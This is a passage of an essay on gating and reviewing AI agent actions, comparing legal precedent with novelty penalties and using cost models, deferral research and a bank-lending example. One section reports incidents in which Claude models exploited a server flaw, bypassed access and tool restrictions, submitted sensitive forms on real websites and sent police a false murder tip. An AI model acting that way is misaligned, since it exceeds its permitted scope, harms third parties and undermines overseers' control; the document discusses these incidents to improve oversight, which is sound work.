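Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, an essay comparing judges with AI models, notes that precedents bind vertically, meaning that a lower court must follow the courts above it. They also bind horizontally, meaning that a court follows its own earlier decisions, though it may have the power to overrule them. Judges also cite decisions that don't bind them, such as those of foreign courts. Hardisty, in *Reflections On Stare Decisis*, explains that courts call these "persuasive".

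A persuasive decision carries only as much weight as its reasoning deserves, but a judge must follow a binding one even if they disagree with it. Schauer (2007), in *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy*, argues that this obligation separates precedent from ordinary analogy. People who argue by analogy choose an earlier case because it helps them, and they can drop it if it stops helping. If the bank's credit committee has ruled that seasonal businesses need a guarantor, a loan officer must ask the oyster farmer for one even if the officer thinks the ruling is foolish.

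Adjudon's record of an agent's own decisions most closely resembles horizontal precedent at the lowest level, which courts give little force. In the US federal system, a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other trial judges, or even the same judge in a later case. Binding precedents come from the appeal courts, where several judges usually hear argument on a disputed point. A record of the credit committee's rulings would therefore be closer to legal precedent than a record of every loan the agent got through.

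### Why judges follow decisions they think are wrong

A judge who agrees with an earlier decision would usually reach the same result without it, so a justification for precedent has to explain why she should follow a decision she thinks is wrong. The usual reasons are equal treatment, reliance, predictability and efficiency. Frederick Schauer's 1987 article *Precedent* is a standard discussion of the question.

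Equal treatment means that two people in the same position should get the same result, whichever judge they come before. One objection is that if the first decision was unjust, repeating it only wrongs a second person. Another is that nobody can apply the principle without knowing what "the same position" means. Schauer, in *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike*, calls the principle largely a useless tautology unless someone supplies a standard of likeness. The oyster farm resembles a ski school in its seasonal income and a café in the size of its loan, and the principle doesn't determine which resemblance matters.

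Reliance and predictability concern people who sign contracts and buy property on the assumption that the law will stay as it is. In a 1932 dissent quoted in the National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions*, Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that in most matters it is more important to settle a rule than to settle it correctly. The objection is that this protects people who have adapted to a bad rule at the expense of those it harms. People also can't rely on a rule they don't know. Loan applicants never see the bank's record, so they can't have planned around it, although the bank benefits from being able to predict its agent's lending.

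Following past decisions saves time because judges don't have to reargue every question from the beginning. This is worthwhile if the earlier decision was roughly right, but a bad rule does harm again in every case that applies it.

Another argument for following past decisions, the argument from modesty, most closely resembles the case for a novelty penalty. If many judges have decided a point one way, a judge who disagrees should consider whether she has missed something. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached the conclusion independently than if they mostly followed one another.

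### How a past decision settles a new case

The philosopher John Horty has built formal models of these practices and develops them in a book (Horty, 2025). Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, explains two of them with an invented dispute about animals on aeroplanes.

Both models describe a case as a set of factors, which are legally relevant facts that each favour one side. Suppose an airline refuses to let a passenger bring his pet crocodile on board, and he sues for discrimination. The factor "restrained" favours the passenger because the crocodile is in a cage, while the factor "risk" favours the airline because the crocodile is a danger to safety or hygiene. The court finds for the airline because of the risk.

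In the *result model*, this decision settles any later case that is at least as strong for the airline. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the airline in the old one, and no factor for the passenger that the old one lacked:

airline's old factors ⊆ airline's new factors

passenger's new factors ⊆ passenger's old factors

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. If the airline could exclude a caged crocodile, it can certainly exclude a loose one.

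The *reason model* also uses the reason the court gave. By finding for the airline because of the risk, even though the crocodile was restrained, the court ranked risk above restraint:

restrained < risk

Under the reason model, later courts may decide as they think best, provided they don't contradict a ranking set by earlier courts. This rule can constrain them more than the result model does. Suppose the crocodile's owner had also failed to warn the airline, but the court found for the airline because of the risk alone. The next passenger brings a caged snake that also poses a risk, but warns the airline. The airline's case is now weaker by one factor, so under the result model the court may decide either way. Under the reason model it must find for the airline, because the passenger's only argument is that the snake is restrained, and an earlier court has already ranked risk above restraint.

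Now suppose a passenger brings an assistance dog on a leash, and the dog also poses a risk. The court can't find for her because the dog is restrained, since that would contradict the crocodile case. It can find for her because the dog is an assistance animal, a factor that the crocodile case didn't include. The rankings are then:

restrained < risk < assistance animal

These are consistent, so the court has *distinguished* the crocodile case, meaning it declined to apply the precedent because the new case differs in a way that matters. The crocodile decision is still good law, and risk still outranks restraint.

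We can compare this with a resemblance score by writing each case as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for every factor present, and taking its cosine similarity to the crocodile case.

| New case | For the passenger | For the airline | Resemblance to the crocodile case | What the crocodile case requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caged alligator | restrained | risk | 1.00 | airline wins |
| Assistance dog on a leash | restrained, assistance animal | risk | 0.82 | either side may win |
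| Loose snake | none | risk | 0.71 | airline wins |
| Loose snake, no warning | none | risk, no warning | 0.50 | airline wins |

The dog's case resembles the precedent more than either snake's does, but it is the only one in the table that the precedent doesn't settle, because it differs in one way that helps the passenger. The snakes' cases differ from the crocodile's only in ways that help the airline, which makes the result more certain. Cosine similarity measures how much two cases differ, regardless of which side the differences favour. Embedding models compare text rather than lists of factors, but a single similarity number from them has the same limitation.

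The bank could face the same problem if it had once declined a ski school because nearly all the school's income came in three months. The oyster farmer's application would look much the same, except for her ten years of sound accounts. Those accounts may be only a small part of the file, but they are a good reason to decide her case differently.

### Limits on distinguishing

Any two cases differ somehow, but under the reason model a court can distinguish an earlier case only by a new factor that favours the other side. The court's reason then constrains later courts, even if the court drew the distinction for convenience. After the dog's case, a passenger with an assistance animal that poses a risk will win unless the airline can point to something new.

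Horty's 2015 paper, *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, describes the result as a shared ranking of reasons that courts build piece by piece. Judges may disagree about how much weight safety deserves in general and still use the same ranking in the cases they have already decided.

The models simplify legal reasoning a good deal. Mullins points out that they leave out the hierarchy of courts and take each case's factors as given, although lawyers often argue about those factors. A later court can also weaken the constraint from a precedent's stated reason by narrowing that reason. It might claim that the dog won because it was an assistance animal *and* on a leash, and so refuse to apply the decision to an unleashed dog. Mullins proves that if courts may always narrow a precedent this way, the reason model reduces to the result model, and therefore treats such narrowing as a limited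 form of overruling.

Precedents can also conflict. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example in which one past case requires a decision for the plaintiff and another requires a decision for the defendant. The facts alone don't determine which to follow. Courts often settle such conflicts by considering which court decided each case and when. If a resemblance score ignored the court and the date, either outcome would score well.

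### How courts overrule a precedent

A court overrules a precedent by declaring that it was wrong and no longer binds. In the airline example, a court would have to overrule the crocodile case to hold that a cage is enough to outweigh the risk. A lower court can't overrule a higher court's decision, however strong its reasons.

A court with the power to overrule a past decision usually wants more reason to do so than a belief that the decision was wrong. The Congressional Research Service report *The Supreme Court's Overruling of Constitutional Precedent* says the US Supreme Court considers whether people now understand the relevant facts differently, and how far individuals, society and government have relied on the decision. The Court has also considered how well the decision was reasoned and whether lower courts can apply its rule in practice. It has never given a complete list of factors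 or said how it weighs them, which the report cites as one reason its overrulings are hard to predict.

The Court is more willing to overrule its interpretations of the Constitution than its interpretations of statutes, because its constitutional mistakes are harder for anyone else to correct. If it misreads a statute, Congress can pass a new one, but amending the Constitution is so difficult that the Court may be the only body able to correct a misreading of it.

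Overruling is rare. The National Constitution Center reports a Library of Congress count of about 232 overruled Supreme Court decisions from 1810 to 2020, or slightly more than one a year. The exact number is debatable because, as GPO's official table *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) notes, the Court sometimes overrules a case without announcing it, so readers must infer the change from later decisions. The count also doesn't measure how many wrong decisions the Court has left in place.

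In 2022 the Court divided over the standard for overruling precedent. *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), which had recognized a constitutional right to abortion. Caputo quotes the majority as writing that following precedent is the norm but "not an inexorable command", and the three dissenters as writing that the majority "abandons stare decisis, a principle central to the rule of law".

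The majority and the dissenters in *Dobbs* disagreed about whether serious error is enough to justify overruling a precedent. The majority held that *Roe* had been badly wrong from the start and that the Court could overrule it without waiting for anything to change. The dissenters replied that a court needs a special reason beyond thinking a precedent wrong, and that the only relevant change was in the Court's membership. On reliance, the majority looked for concrete plans of the kind people make about property and contracts, while the dissenters counted the ways women had organized their lives around the right as reliance too. When an agent departs from past practice, a reviewer could similarly ask whether the facts have changed or only the agent's assessment of them.

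### Where a resemblance score differs

In court, the parties argue about which similarities matter. Caputo cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's observation that any two things are alike in infinitely many ways and different in infinitely many others. Reasoning from past cases therefore needs a theory of relevance, which can't come from the cases alone. A resemblance score fixes in advance which similarities count, based on what an embedding model learned from general text. The word "oysters" might affect the score more than ten years of accounts, and the farmer would have no chance to object.

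A case with no precedent is open, and its novelty doesn't count against either side. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, explains this with an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A town bans vehicles from its park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles or an old military truck proposed as a memorial. The judge has to decide by considering things like the rule's purpose, and her decision helps settle the next case.

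Under this approach, the bank would decide the first oyster farm's loan application on its merits and use that decision as a guide for the second. The café loan with no repayments for eighteen months departs from precedent, so the agent would have to point to a relevant difference or argue that the usual terms were wrong.

An agent warrants more suspicion than a judge. A judge hears from both sides, can ask for more evidence, and knows that the loser may appeal, whereas an agent may misread an unfamiliar application without anyone noticing. That risk justifies sending the oyster loan to review, but the reviewer shouldn't count the lack of precedent against the farmer.

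Judges in the higher courts also publish their reasons. In the reason model, later courts must respect the stated reason whether or not it was what persuaded the judge. This is useful for language models, whose explanations may not match how they reached their answers. If the bank stored the oyster loan with the reason "ten years of accounts show enough cash for the summer", a loan officer could check whether a salmon farm meets the same condition. With only a stored vector, she could learn how close the salmon farm is to the oyster farm, but not whether the reason for lending applies. However, somebody has to write and check the reasons, which takes some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

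Finally, the law has a procedure for correcting mistakes. The losing side can often appeal, and a decision no longer binds anyone once a court with the authority to overrule it does so. A resemblance score has no such procedure, but a bank could let its credit committee mark past decisions as wrong and exclude them from the comparison. The committee would need to act faster than courts, which must wait for someone to bring a suitable case, because an agent may repeat an error thousands of times in a week.

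### An experiment with binding precedents

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether past cases guide decisions better than written rules. They asked people and a language model to decide whether to keep or remove Reddit comments and to rate the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, in each case trying to match the judgments of a particular group. The five groups were the moderators of three Reddit forums and two sets of toxicity raters. Both sets of raters had often seen toxic posts, and one had also been the target of such posts.

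The 95 participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 people from a survey platform. Some worked from the forum's published rules or the instructions for toxicity raters. Others saw the 15 past cases closest to the new one by cosine similarity, along with the group's decision on each, and marked those that applied as precedents. The most common decision among the marked cases then became the decision for the new case. The language model GPT-4 Turbo followed the same steps.

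The gains from using precedents instead of rules, in percentage points of accuracy, were:

| Group | People | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity raters, never targeted | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity raters, targeted | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |

The gains were statistically significant in the first four groups for both people and the language model. In r/AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's personal conflicts, neither gain was significant. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators' tolerance of ambiguous comments may explain the difference. Some samples were small, and the r/Coronavirus result for people comes from a single batch of ten comments.

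The participants who marked precedents also gave a final decision, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on rules, so precedents improved accuracy there only when they bound the result. In r/AmItheAsshole the pattern reversed, and free decisions were significantly more accurate than rule-based ones, by 20.0 points. Chen and Zhang didn't test free decisions with the language model because the full set of precedents was too long to fit in a single input.

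This method uses resemblance more carefully than a novelty penalty does, because similarity only selects the candidate cases and a person or a model then judges which of them are relevant. Relying on one or three cases gave unpredictable results, possibly because a small change in the similarity ranking could exclude a relevant case. Any score based on the single nearest decision may have the same problem.

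The method handles unprecedented cases badly, though. If the participant marks none of the 15 past cases as relevant, the method still copies the decision from the closest one. It would decide the oyster farm's case by the nearest past loan, whereas a judge would treat the question as open.

The larger difficulty is how Chen and Zhang define accuracy. A decision about a Reddit comment was accurate if it matched what the moderators had done, and a decision about toxicity was accurate if it matched the group's average rating, rounded to a whole number. The precedents came from the same body of judgments as the answers, so the experiment measures how well past cases help someone reproduce a group's decisions, not whether those decisions were right. If the r/Games moderators had wrongly removed a certain kind of joke, a participant who corrected the mistake would score worse than one who copied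 it.

This matters less when the aim is to learn what a group finds toxic, because the group's own ratings are a reasonable standard. But a loan can be judged by whether the borrower repays it. When participants decided freely, they may have matched the record less often because they were careless or because their decisions were sometimes better, and the experiment counts both as errors. It is therefore good evidence that binding precedents make decisions more consistent with past practice, but it can't show how many correct departures they prevent.

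### Whether AI alignment has the same structure as law

Caputo makes a broader case for learning from the courts, arguing that alignment, the effort to make AI models act in accordance with human values, shares a structure with jurisprudence, the study of what law is and how judges should decide. A judge works from patterns in precedents, and a language model works from patterns in its training data. In both cases the patterns may support several answers to a new question, so something else has to guide the choice. A judge may turn to justice or public policy, and developers train models to follow principles such as helpfulness and fairness. Both fields deal with how to control powerful decision-makers in situations that nobody foresaw.

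Caputo then matches two alignment methods with two legal theories. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow a written set of principles, resembles Ronald Dworkin's theory that judges should look for interpretations that fit past decisions, then choose the one that shows the law in its best moral light. Case-based alignment, which guides a model with decided examples, resembles Sunstein's view that judges reason mainly by comparing cases. On that view, people can agree that a particular decision is right without agreeing on why. Caputo recommends combining the two methods, so that examples show what the principles mean and principles show which features of the examples matter.

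This is a reasonable argument for giving agents past decisions to consult, but a much weaker one for scoring decisions by how closely they resemble past ones. In Dworkin's theory, fit with the past narrows the choice but may leave several answers. A resemblance score measures something like fit but has no second step for choosing among those answers. Sunstein's theory needs a standard for which similarities matter, and the score relies on an unstated one.

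The analogy between precedents and training data is also loose. A precedent binds because a court with authority decided it, while training data include whatever people happened to write. Another weakness, which Caputo recognizes, is that language models tend to reproduce the majority view in their data. A correct departure starts out as a minority view, so a system built on common patterns is poorly suited to recognizing one.

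Caputo comes closest to a novelty penalty in proposing a check on human judges. A model trained on past cases would assess whether a judge's decision was consistent with them, which might expose judges who decide by personal preference and find a justification afterwards. Caputo thinks such a model could be more objective than a person because it would have no political stake in the outcome. The check could be valuable if it were used to ask a judge for a fuller explanation. But past cases also contain the preferences of earlier judges, and the model would learn to treat following those preferences as part of being consistent.

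Caputo acknowledges that the model would also have to account for how the law changes and when it should. In *Schenck v. United States* (1919), the Supreme Court allowed the government to punish speech that created a "clear and present danger". Fifty years later, in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, the Court replaced that test with "imminent lawless action", which protects more speech. A model trained on the earlier cases could have identified the new test as unusual, but that would not have shown which test was better.

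## What it costs to stop or delay an unusual action that is right

If a gate blocks a correct unusual action, everything the action would have gained is lost. Sending the action to review loses some of that gain to delay and takes up the reviewer's time. If the action is wrong, either choice prevents a loss. Whether to hold an action depends on how large these gains and losses are and how likely the action is to be right.

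### Acting, reviewing or blocking

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, as when a machine that reads handwritten digits passes the illegible ones to a clerk. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* describes the cost model, in which a wrong answer has one cost and declining has another. The system should decline when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of declining. If a wrong answer costs 10 and declining costs 2, the machine should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. For any given error rate, this rule declines as few cases as possible.

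The bank's gate has slightly more to weigh, because a right action brings a gain and review delays it. Suppose a right action gains 10, a review costs 2, and the delay uses up a fifth of the gain. Suppose also that the reviewer catches every error and approves every right action. If L is the loss from a wrong action, the results are:

| Choice | If the action is right | If the action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
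| Act | 10 | −L |
| Review | 8 − 2 = 6 | −2 |
| Block | 0 | 0 |

If p is the chance that the action is right, the expected values are:

act = 10p − L(1 − p)

review = 8p − 2

block = 0

Review is better than blocking when p is above 0.25. Acting is better than review when

p > (L − 2) / (L + 2)

The agent should act without review only when p, the probability that the action is right, is above a threshold. A review saves L − 2 if the action is wrong and wastes 4 if it is right, so the threshold is (L − 2) / (L + 2). That is about 0.96 if a wrong action loses 100, and about 0.67 if it loses 10.

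If an action is 95% likely to be right and an error loses 10, acting is worth 9.0 and review is worth 5.6, so a needless review loses 3.4 and blocking the action loses the full 9.0. If an error loses 100, acting is worth only 4.5 and the review is worth having. The oyster farmer's loan is closer to the second case, since a default could cost the bank many times what it would earn in interest. An email asking her for a missing tax return is closer to the first, even if the agent has never written to an oyster farmer before.

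### Deferring to a reviewer who can also be wrong

Chow's model gives declining a fixed cost, regardless of who takes over. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, consider a system that hands difficult cases to an expert who makes mistakes too. If all errors are equally bad, the system should defer when the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right about that particular case. With a cost for consulting the expert, the rule becomes:

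defer if p ≤ m − c

Here m is the expert's chance of being right and c is the cost of consulting the expert, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Suppose the agent has a 0.80 chance of being right about the oyster farm and c is 0.05. A loan officer with years of experience lending to fishing businesses might be right 95% of the time, so the agent should defer. An officer who has only lent to cafés and shops might be right 75% of the time, so the agent should decide by itself. A resemblance score doesn't measure the officer's chance of being right, because it compares the case with the agent's past cases, not the officer's.

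The expert may also know things the model doesn't. The loan officer can telephone the farmer, for example. Mozannar and Sontag's method can learn when such knowledge helps without having access to it, as long as the training data show how often the expert was right in similar cases. Each training example contains the case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The model has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for "defer", and training minimizes

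loss = −log P(right answer) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

Training always raises the probability of the right answer, and it raises the probability of deferring only when the expert was right. In that case the two compete, because the probabilities of all the outputs add up to 1. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing the training loss leads to the best possible division of cases between model and expert, provided there are no limits on what the model can represent.

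They also give an example of why the model should learn to answer and to defer at the same time. The data contain two groups, and the expert is always right about the larger one. The model can only separate answers with a straight line. If it is trained alone, it fits one line to both groups and is likely to do badly on each. Training it together with the rule for deferring lets it leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one well. The best division of work may therefore give the common cases to people and the less common ones to the model, which is the opposite of what a novelty penalty does.

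*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes extensions to several experts, which would let the bank send the oyster farm's loan to an agricultural lender. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) covers experts who vary. But these methods learn from cases with known answers, and the bank has few of those for unusual loans, so it may not know how well its officers judge them either.

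### How much novelty should lower confidence

If the gate compares p with a threshold, novelty should lower p only as far as it predicts error. The right penalty for an unusual decision is

penalty = stated confidence − share of such decisions that turn out right

where "such decisions" means unusual ones with the same stated confidence. Suppose the agent states 0.80 for a number of unusual loans. If 65% of them turn out well, the penalty should be 0.15. If 80% do, it should be zero, because the agent has already allowed for the unfamiliarity. If 85% do, the gate should raise the agent's confidence.

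Subtracting a penalty from a probability that is already calibrated for unusual cases counts novelty twice. In the weighted score worked through earlier, the oyster loan's low resemblance lowered its score by 0.24. If the bank subtracted that from an accurate 0.80, the result would be 0.56. When a wrong action loses 10, the bank would then choose review, which is worth 4.4, over acting, which is worth 6.0. When a wrong action loses 100, the bank would choose review at either probability, so the deduction changes nothing.

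The stakes of an action should affect the confidence threshold, not the confidence score. A bank may reasonably want to be more careful with a large payment than with an email, but the payment isn't more likely to be wrong just because an error would cost more. If the bank lowers the confidence score for large payments, reviewers can't tell whether a low score means "probably wrong" or "expensive if wrong". If it also sets a higher threshold for payments, it counts the stakes twice. Layerup, an insurance-software company, lets its customers set different thresholds for different product lines, so they can account for the stakes separately from the likelihood of error.

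Layerup's treatment of related problems is harder to justify. When it detects correlated weaknesses in a case, it deducts more than the sum of their separate penalties. Its example is a poor scan of the main income document together with a disagreement between documents about income. If the scanner misread a digit, the disagreement is another sign of the bad scan, and the software should deduct less than the sum. A larger deduction makes sense if each problem makes the other harder to resolve, as when nobody can read the document that would show which income figure is right. The same question applies to a novelty penalty whenever the model states a lower probability because the case is unfamiliar, since the low resemblance score then has the same cause.

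### What flagging unusual actions catches

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 50 are unusual, and that 30% of the unusual actions and 2% of the ordinary ones are wrong. That makes 15 errors among the unusual actions and 19 among the 950 ordinary ones. An unusual action is fifteen times as likely to be wrong, but most of the errors are in ordinary actions because there are far more of them.

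Flagging the unusual actions for review catches 15 of the 34 errors and delays 35 correct departures. With the costs used above, the totals for all 1,000 actions are:

| Policy | Errors caught | Right actions held | Total if an error loses 10 | Total if an error loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act on everything | 0 | 0 | 9,320 | 6,260 |
| Review the unusual | 15 | 35 delayed | 9,300 | 7,590 |
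| Block the unusual | 15 | 35 stopped | 9,120 | 7,410 |
| Review everything | 34 | 966 delayed | 5,728 | 5,728 |

When an error loses 100, reviewing the unusual actions is clearly the best of these policies. When an error loses 10, reviewing them is slightly worse than having no gate. Review breaks even when about 4% of unusual actions are wrong at the high stakes and 33% at the low stakes. So a bank with a lot to lose needs only weak evidence that its agent's unusual actions go wrong to justify reviewing them, while a bank with little to lose needs strong evidence.

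A gate can do better if it can tell which unusual actions are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a second check, such as whether the accounts cover the repayments, divides the 50 into 20 that are 60% wrong and 30 that are 10% wrong. At the low stakes, reviewing only the 20 and acting on the other 30 brings in 264, compared with 200 for acting on all 50 and 180 for reviewing them all. It catches 12 of the 15 errors and delays 8 correct actions, compared with 35 when all 50 are reviewed.

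### Why thin data may still justify a deduction

The objection about double counting depends on the agent's confidence being accurate for unusual decisions, where it is least likely to be. In the example above, an agent that stated 0.966 for every action would be perfectly calibrated over the whole 1,000. But it would be right on 98% of the ordinary actions and only 70% of the unusual ones. Lowering its confidence by 0.266 for unusual actions would correct an error that doesn't show up in the overall figure.

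*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) finds that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A bank could apply this by setting one threshold for ordinary loans and another for unusual ones. This would work much like a novelty penalty, except that the bank would base the gap between the thresholds on how its loans turned out.

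A deduction is justified when the agent's estimates tend to be too high, but not when they are merely uncertain. If the oyster loan is equally likely to have a 0.65 or 0.95 chance of being right, the expected value of acting is the same as if the chance were known to be 0.80. The argument for pessimism in offline reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect overestimates. An agent that chose an unusual loan structure over several ordinary ones may have done so because it overrated the unusual one. This argument applies less well to the oyster farmer, since the agent offered her standard terms and didn't choose her from a list of applicants.

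The right size for the deduction is hard to measure. If 35 of 50 unusual actions were right, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.83. When an error loses 100, that whole range is far below the threshold of 0.96, so the bank can send unusual actions to review without knowing the rate precisely. When an error loses 10, the threshold of 0.67 falls inside the range, and the bank can't tell whether its gate helps. For the first oyster farm there is no rate to measure, so the bank has to decide which past loans are similar enough to count.

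### Whether a score that is too high is worse than one that is too low

Layerup's principle is that a score set too high is more dangerous than one set too low, and this holds for any single mistake in the worked example. Sending a right action to review loses 4. Letting a wrong action through loses 8 more than reviewing it if an error loses 10, and 98 more if an error loses 100.

But low scores on right actions may be much more common than high scores on wrong ones. At the low stakes, reviews cause a net loss when they hold more than two right actions for each error they catch. At the high stakes, the limit is between 24 and 25 right actions per error. The 50 unusual actions include 35 right ones and 15 wrong ones, or about 2.3 to 1, so the principle leads to a small loss at the low stakes and a large gain at the high stakes. It is a sensible default for life insurance, where one bad policy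 can be very expensive, but a poor one for routine correspondence.

The principle also assumes that a low score leads only to a review. If the gate blocks the action instead, each mistaken low score results in a loss of 10. In Layerup's design, a case below the lower threshold gets no recommendation and goes to a senior underwriter, who must work from the evidence and a list of open questions. That probably takes longer than checking a recommendation.

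Layerup has a safeguard against a sudden large increase in reviews. Before an insurer adopts a revised operating procedure, the software reruns a set of historical cases. By default, it rejects the revision if the share of cases in any tier (no mandatory review, optional review or mandatory escalation) changes by more than five percentage points. This would catch a new rule that sends far more cases to underwriters. But if the old procedure already sent too many, the check would help preserve that excess.

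### When reviewers miss errors

So far the reviewer has caught every error. If the reviewer catches only a share r of them, the value of a review falls to

review = 8p − 2 − L(1 − p)(1 − r)

The range of p where review is best then shrinks quickly. Blocking is better below that range, and acting is better above it.

| Errors the reviewer catches | Review is best if an error loses 10 | Review is best if an error loses 100 |
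|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.25 to 0.67 | 0.25 to 0.96 |
| 70% | 0.45 to 0.56 | 0.84 to 0.94 |
| 50% | never | 0.90 to 0.92 |

The unusual actions in the example have a p of 0.70. At the high stakes, they are worth reviewing if the reviewer is perfect, but if the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the bank would do better to block them all. It would then lose the 35 correct actions instead of just delaying them. Reviewers may also reject correct actions because they look strange, which would make review even less valuable. An institution that wants to benefit from unusual decisions therefore has to invest in good reviewers, especially where mistakes are expensive.

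The number of cases matters too, if reviewers become less careful as their queue grows. Suppose a loan officer reviews only the 50 unusual actions and catches 90% of the errors among them, on average 13.5 out of 15. The bank then lowers its tolerance, which adds 150 ordinary actions containing three more errors. If her catch rate falls to 60% with the longer queue, she catches only 10.8 of the 18 errors. The stricter gate lets more errors through and delays another 147 right actions. Each extra case also lengthens the wait for every case behind it, so the loss from delay isn't really a fixed fifth of the gain.

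Agents can produce far more activity than people can check. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. To look for others, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan flagged 9.2 million, less than 2%. At a minute each, reviewing these would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had Claude do it. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. This was a search through past activity for something very rare, so it doesn't indicate how many of a bank's flags would be useful. It does suggest the reviewer at a busy gate will often be another model. A model is fast and doesn't get tired, but if it resembles the agent, it may misread the same unfamiliar cases.

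A human reviewer may also defer to the score on the screen. A loan officer who sees 0.66 beside the oyster loan might think something is wrong with the loan, although the score is low mainly because the bank has never lent to an oyster farm. Novelty would then count against the farmer twice, when the gate held her loan and when the officer judged it. In the survey of clinicians described earlier, nearly half wanted to see no AI recommendation when the system had data on too few similar patients, but this preference doesn't show that they would decide better without one. A bank could test whether seeing the score makes its officers' decisions worse by mixing some decisions it knows to be right or wrong into the queue, showing the score to only half the officers and comparing their results.

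### Unintended actions on live websites

The examples so far have mostly shown what is lost by holding actions that were right. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that somebody should have held. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

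In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. It had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and sending anything destructive, but not from submitting forms.

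The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the company told the police on October 7. The police website had marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic described the real-world impact of the incidents it reported as minimal. The police called the delay unacceptable and said that their own safeguards didn't make the false tip less serious.

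Holding the form before submission would have lost very little here, since sending a real tip adds almost nothing to a test. Submitting it could have done much more harm, to investigators and a grieving family. A company that considers only its own losses will set its threshold too low for actions like this one.

It is less clear that a novelty penalty would have caught the tip. The agent was working on random web pages, so a penalty for unfamiliar situations might have flagged most of the test. A penalty for unfamiliar actions might have missed the tip, because filling in a form is ordinary for such an agent. A simple rule to hold anything addressed to a government agency would have been more reliable.

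But someone has to think of such a rule in advance, and the people who wrote the instructions hadn't thought of forms. Comparison with past behaviour can sometimes catch an action that nobody thought to forbid, and so can Layerup's deduction for facts that no rule covers. Either approach would delay some harmless actions, which would be reasonable at these stakes.

The case for a novelty penalty is stronger for the workarounds. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. An agent may be quite confident in a workaround because it does complete the task. In that case its confidence is a poor warning, but comparing its actions with how agents normally fetch a page could show that they were unusual.

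After the incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. In the terms of the worked example, it chose to block, which stops the harmful actions but also every useful test that needs the live internet. The longer the company lacks a check that can distinguish the two, the more useful tests it loses.

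## Whether evaluators mark down good work for being unusual

A gate that sends unusual actions to review relies on the reviewer to approve the good ones. If reviewers mark down anything unfamiliar, they will reject some correct actions that review should have saved, and the full gain from each will be lost. To show such a bias, a study has to find that unusual work scores lower than familiar work of the same merit, because unusual work may be worse on average. The best evidence on human reviewers comes from research funding, where scientists judge one another's proposals.

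### Scientists scoring grant proposals

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment in a real grant competition at an American medical school. Researchers submitted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease. The school recruited 142 of its scientists as evaluators, and each rated the likely impact of 15 randomly assigned proposals on a scale of 1 to 10, for a total of 2,130 scores. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

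To measure novelty, Boudreau and colleagues had a librarian describe each proposal with keywords from a standard medical vocabulary, about 12 on average. They then calculated the share of keyword pairs in each proposal that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of medical research. A proposal with 12 keywords has 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 pairs, so if 6 of them were new, the share would be about 9%. They ranked the proposals by this share, which is like a resemblance score in reverse because it is higher when a proposal is less like the existing medical literature.

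The estimated difference between the least and the most novel proposal was 2.67 points out of 10, after controlling for the topic, the author's publication record and features of the proposal such as its number of references. This estimate used only 689 of the scores, because the controls were available only for authors from the same university. The difference was larger in stricter models, at 3.10 points with more detail about the author's record and 2.80 with an adjustment for how far the proposal lay from the evaluator's own field.

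Evaluators gave slightly novel proposals higher scores, though, and most of the fall in scores came from the most novel fifth. A penalty that grows steadily as resemblance drops, like the one in Adjudon's weighted score, would therefore be harsher on mildly unusual work than the evaluators were.

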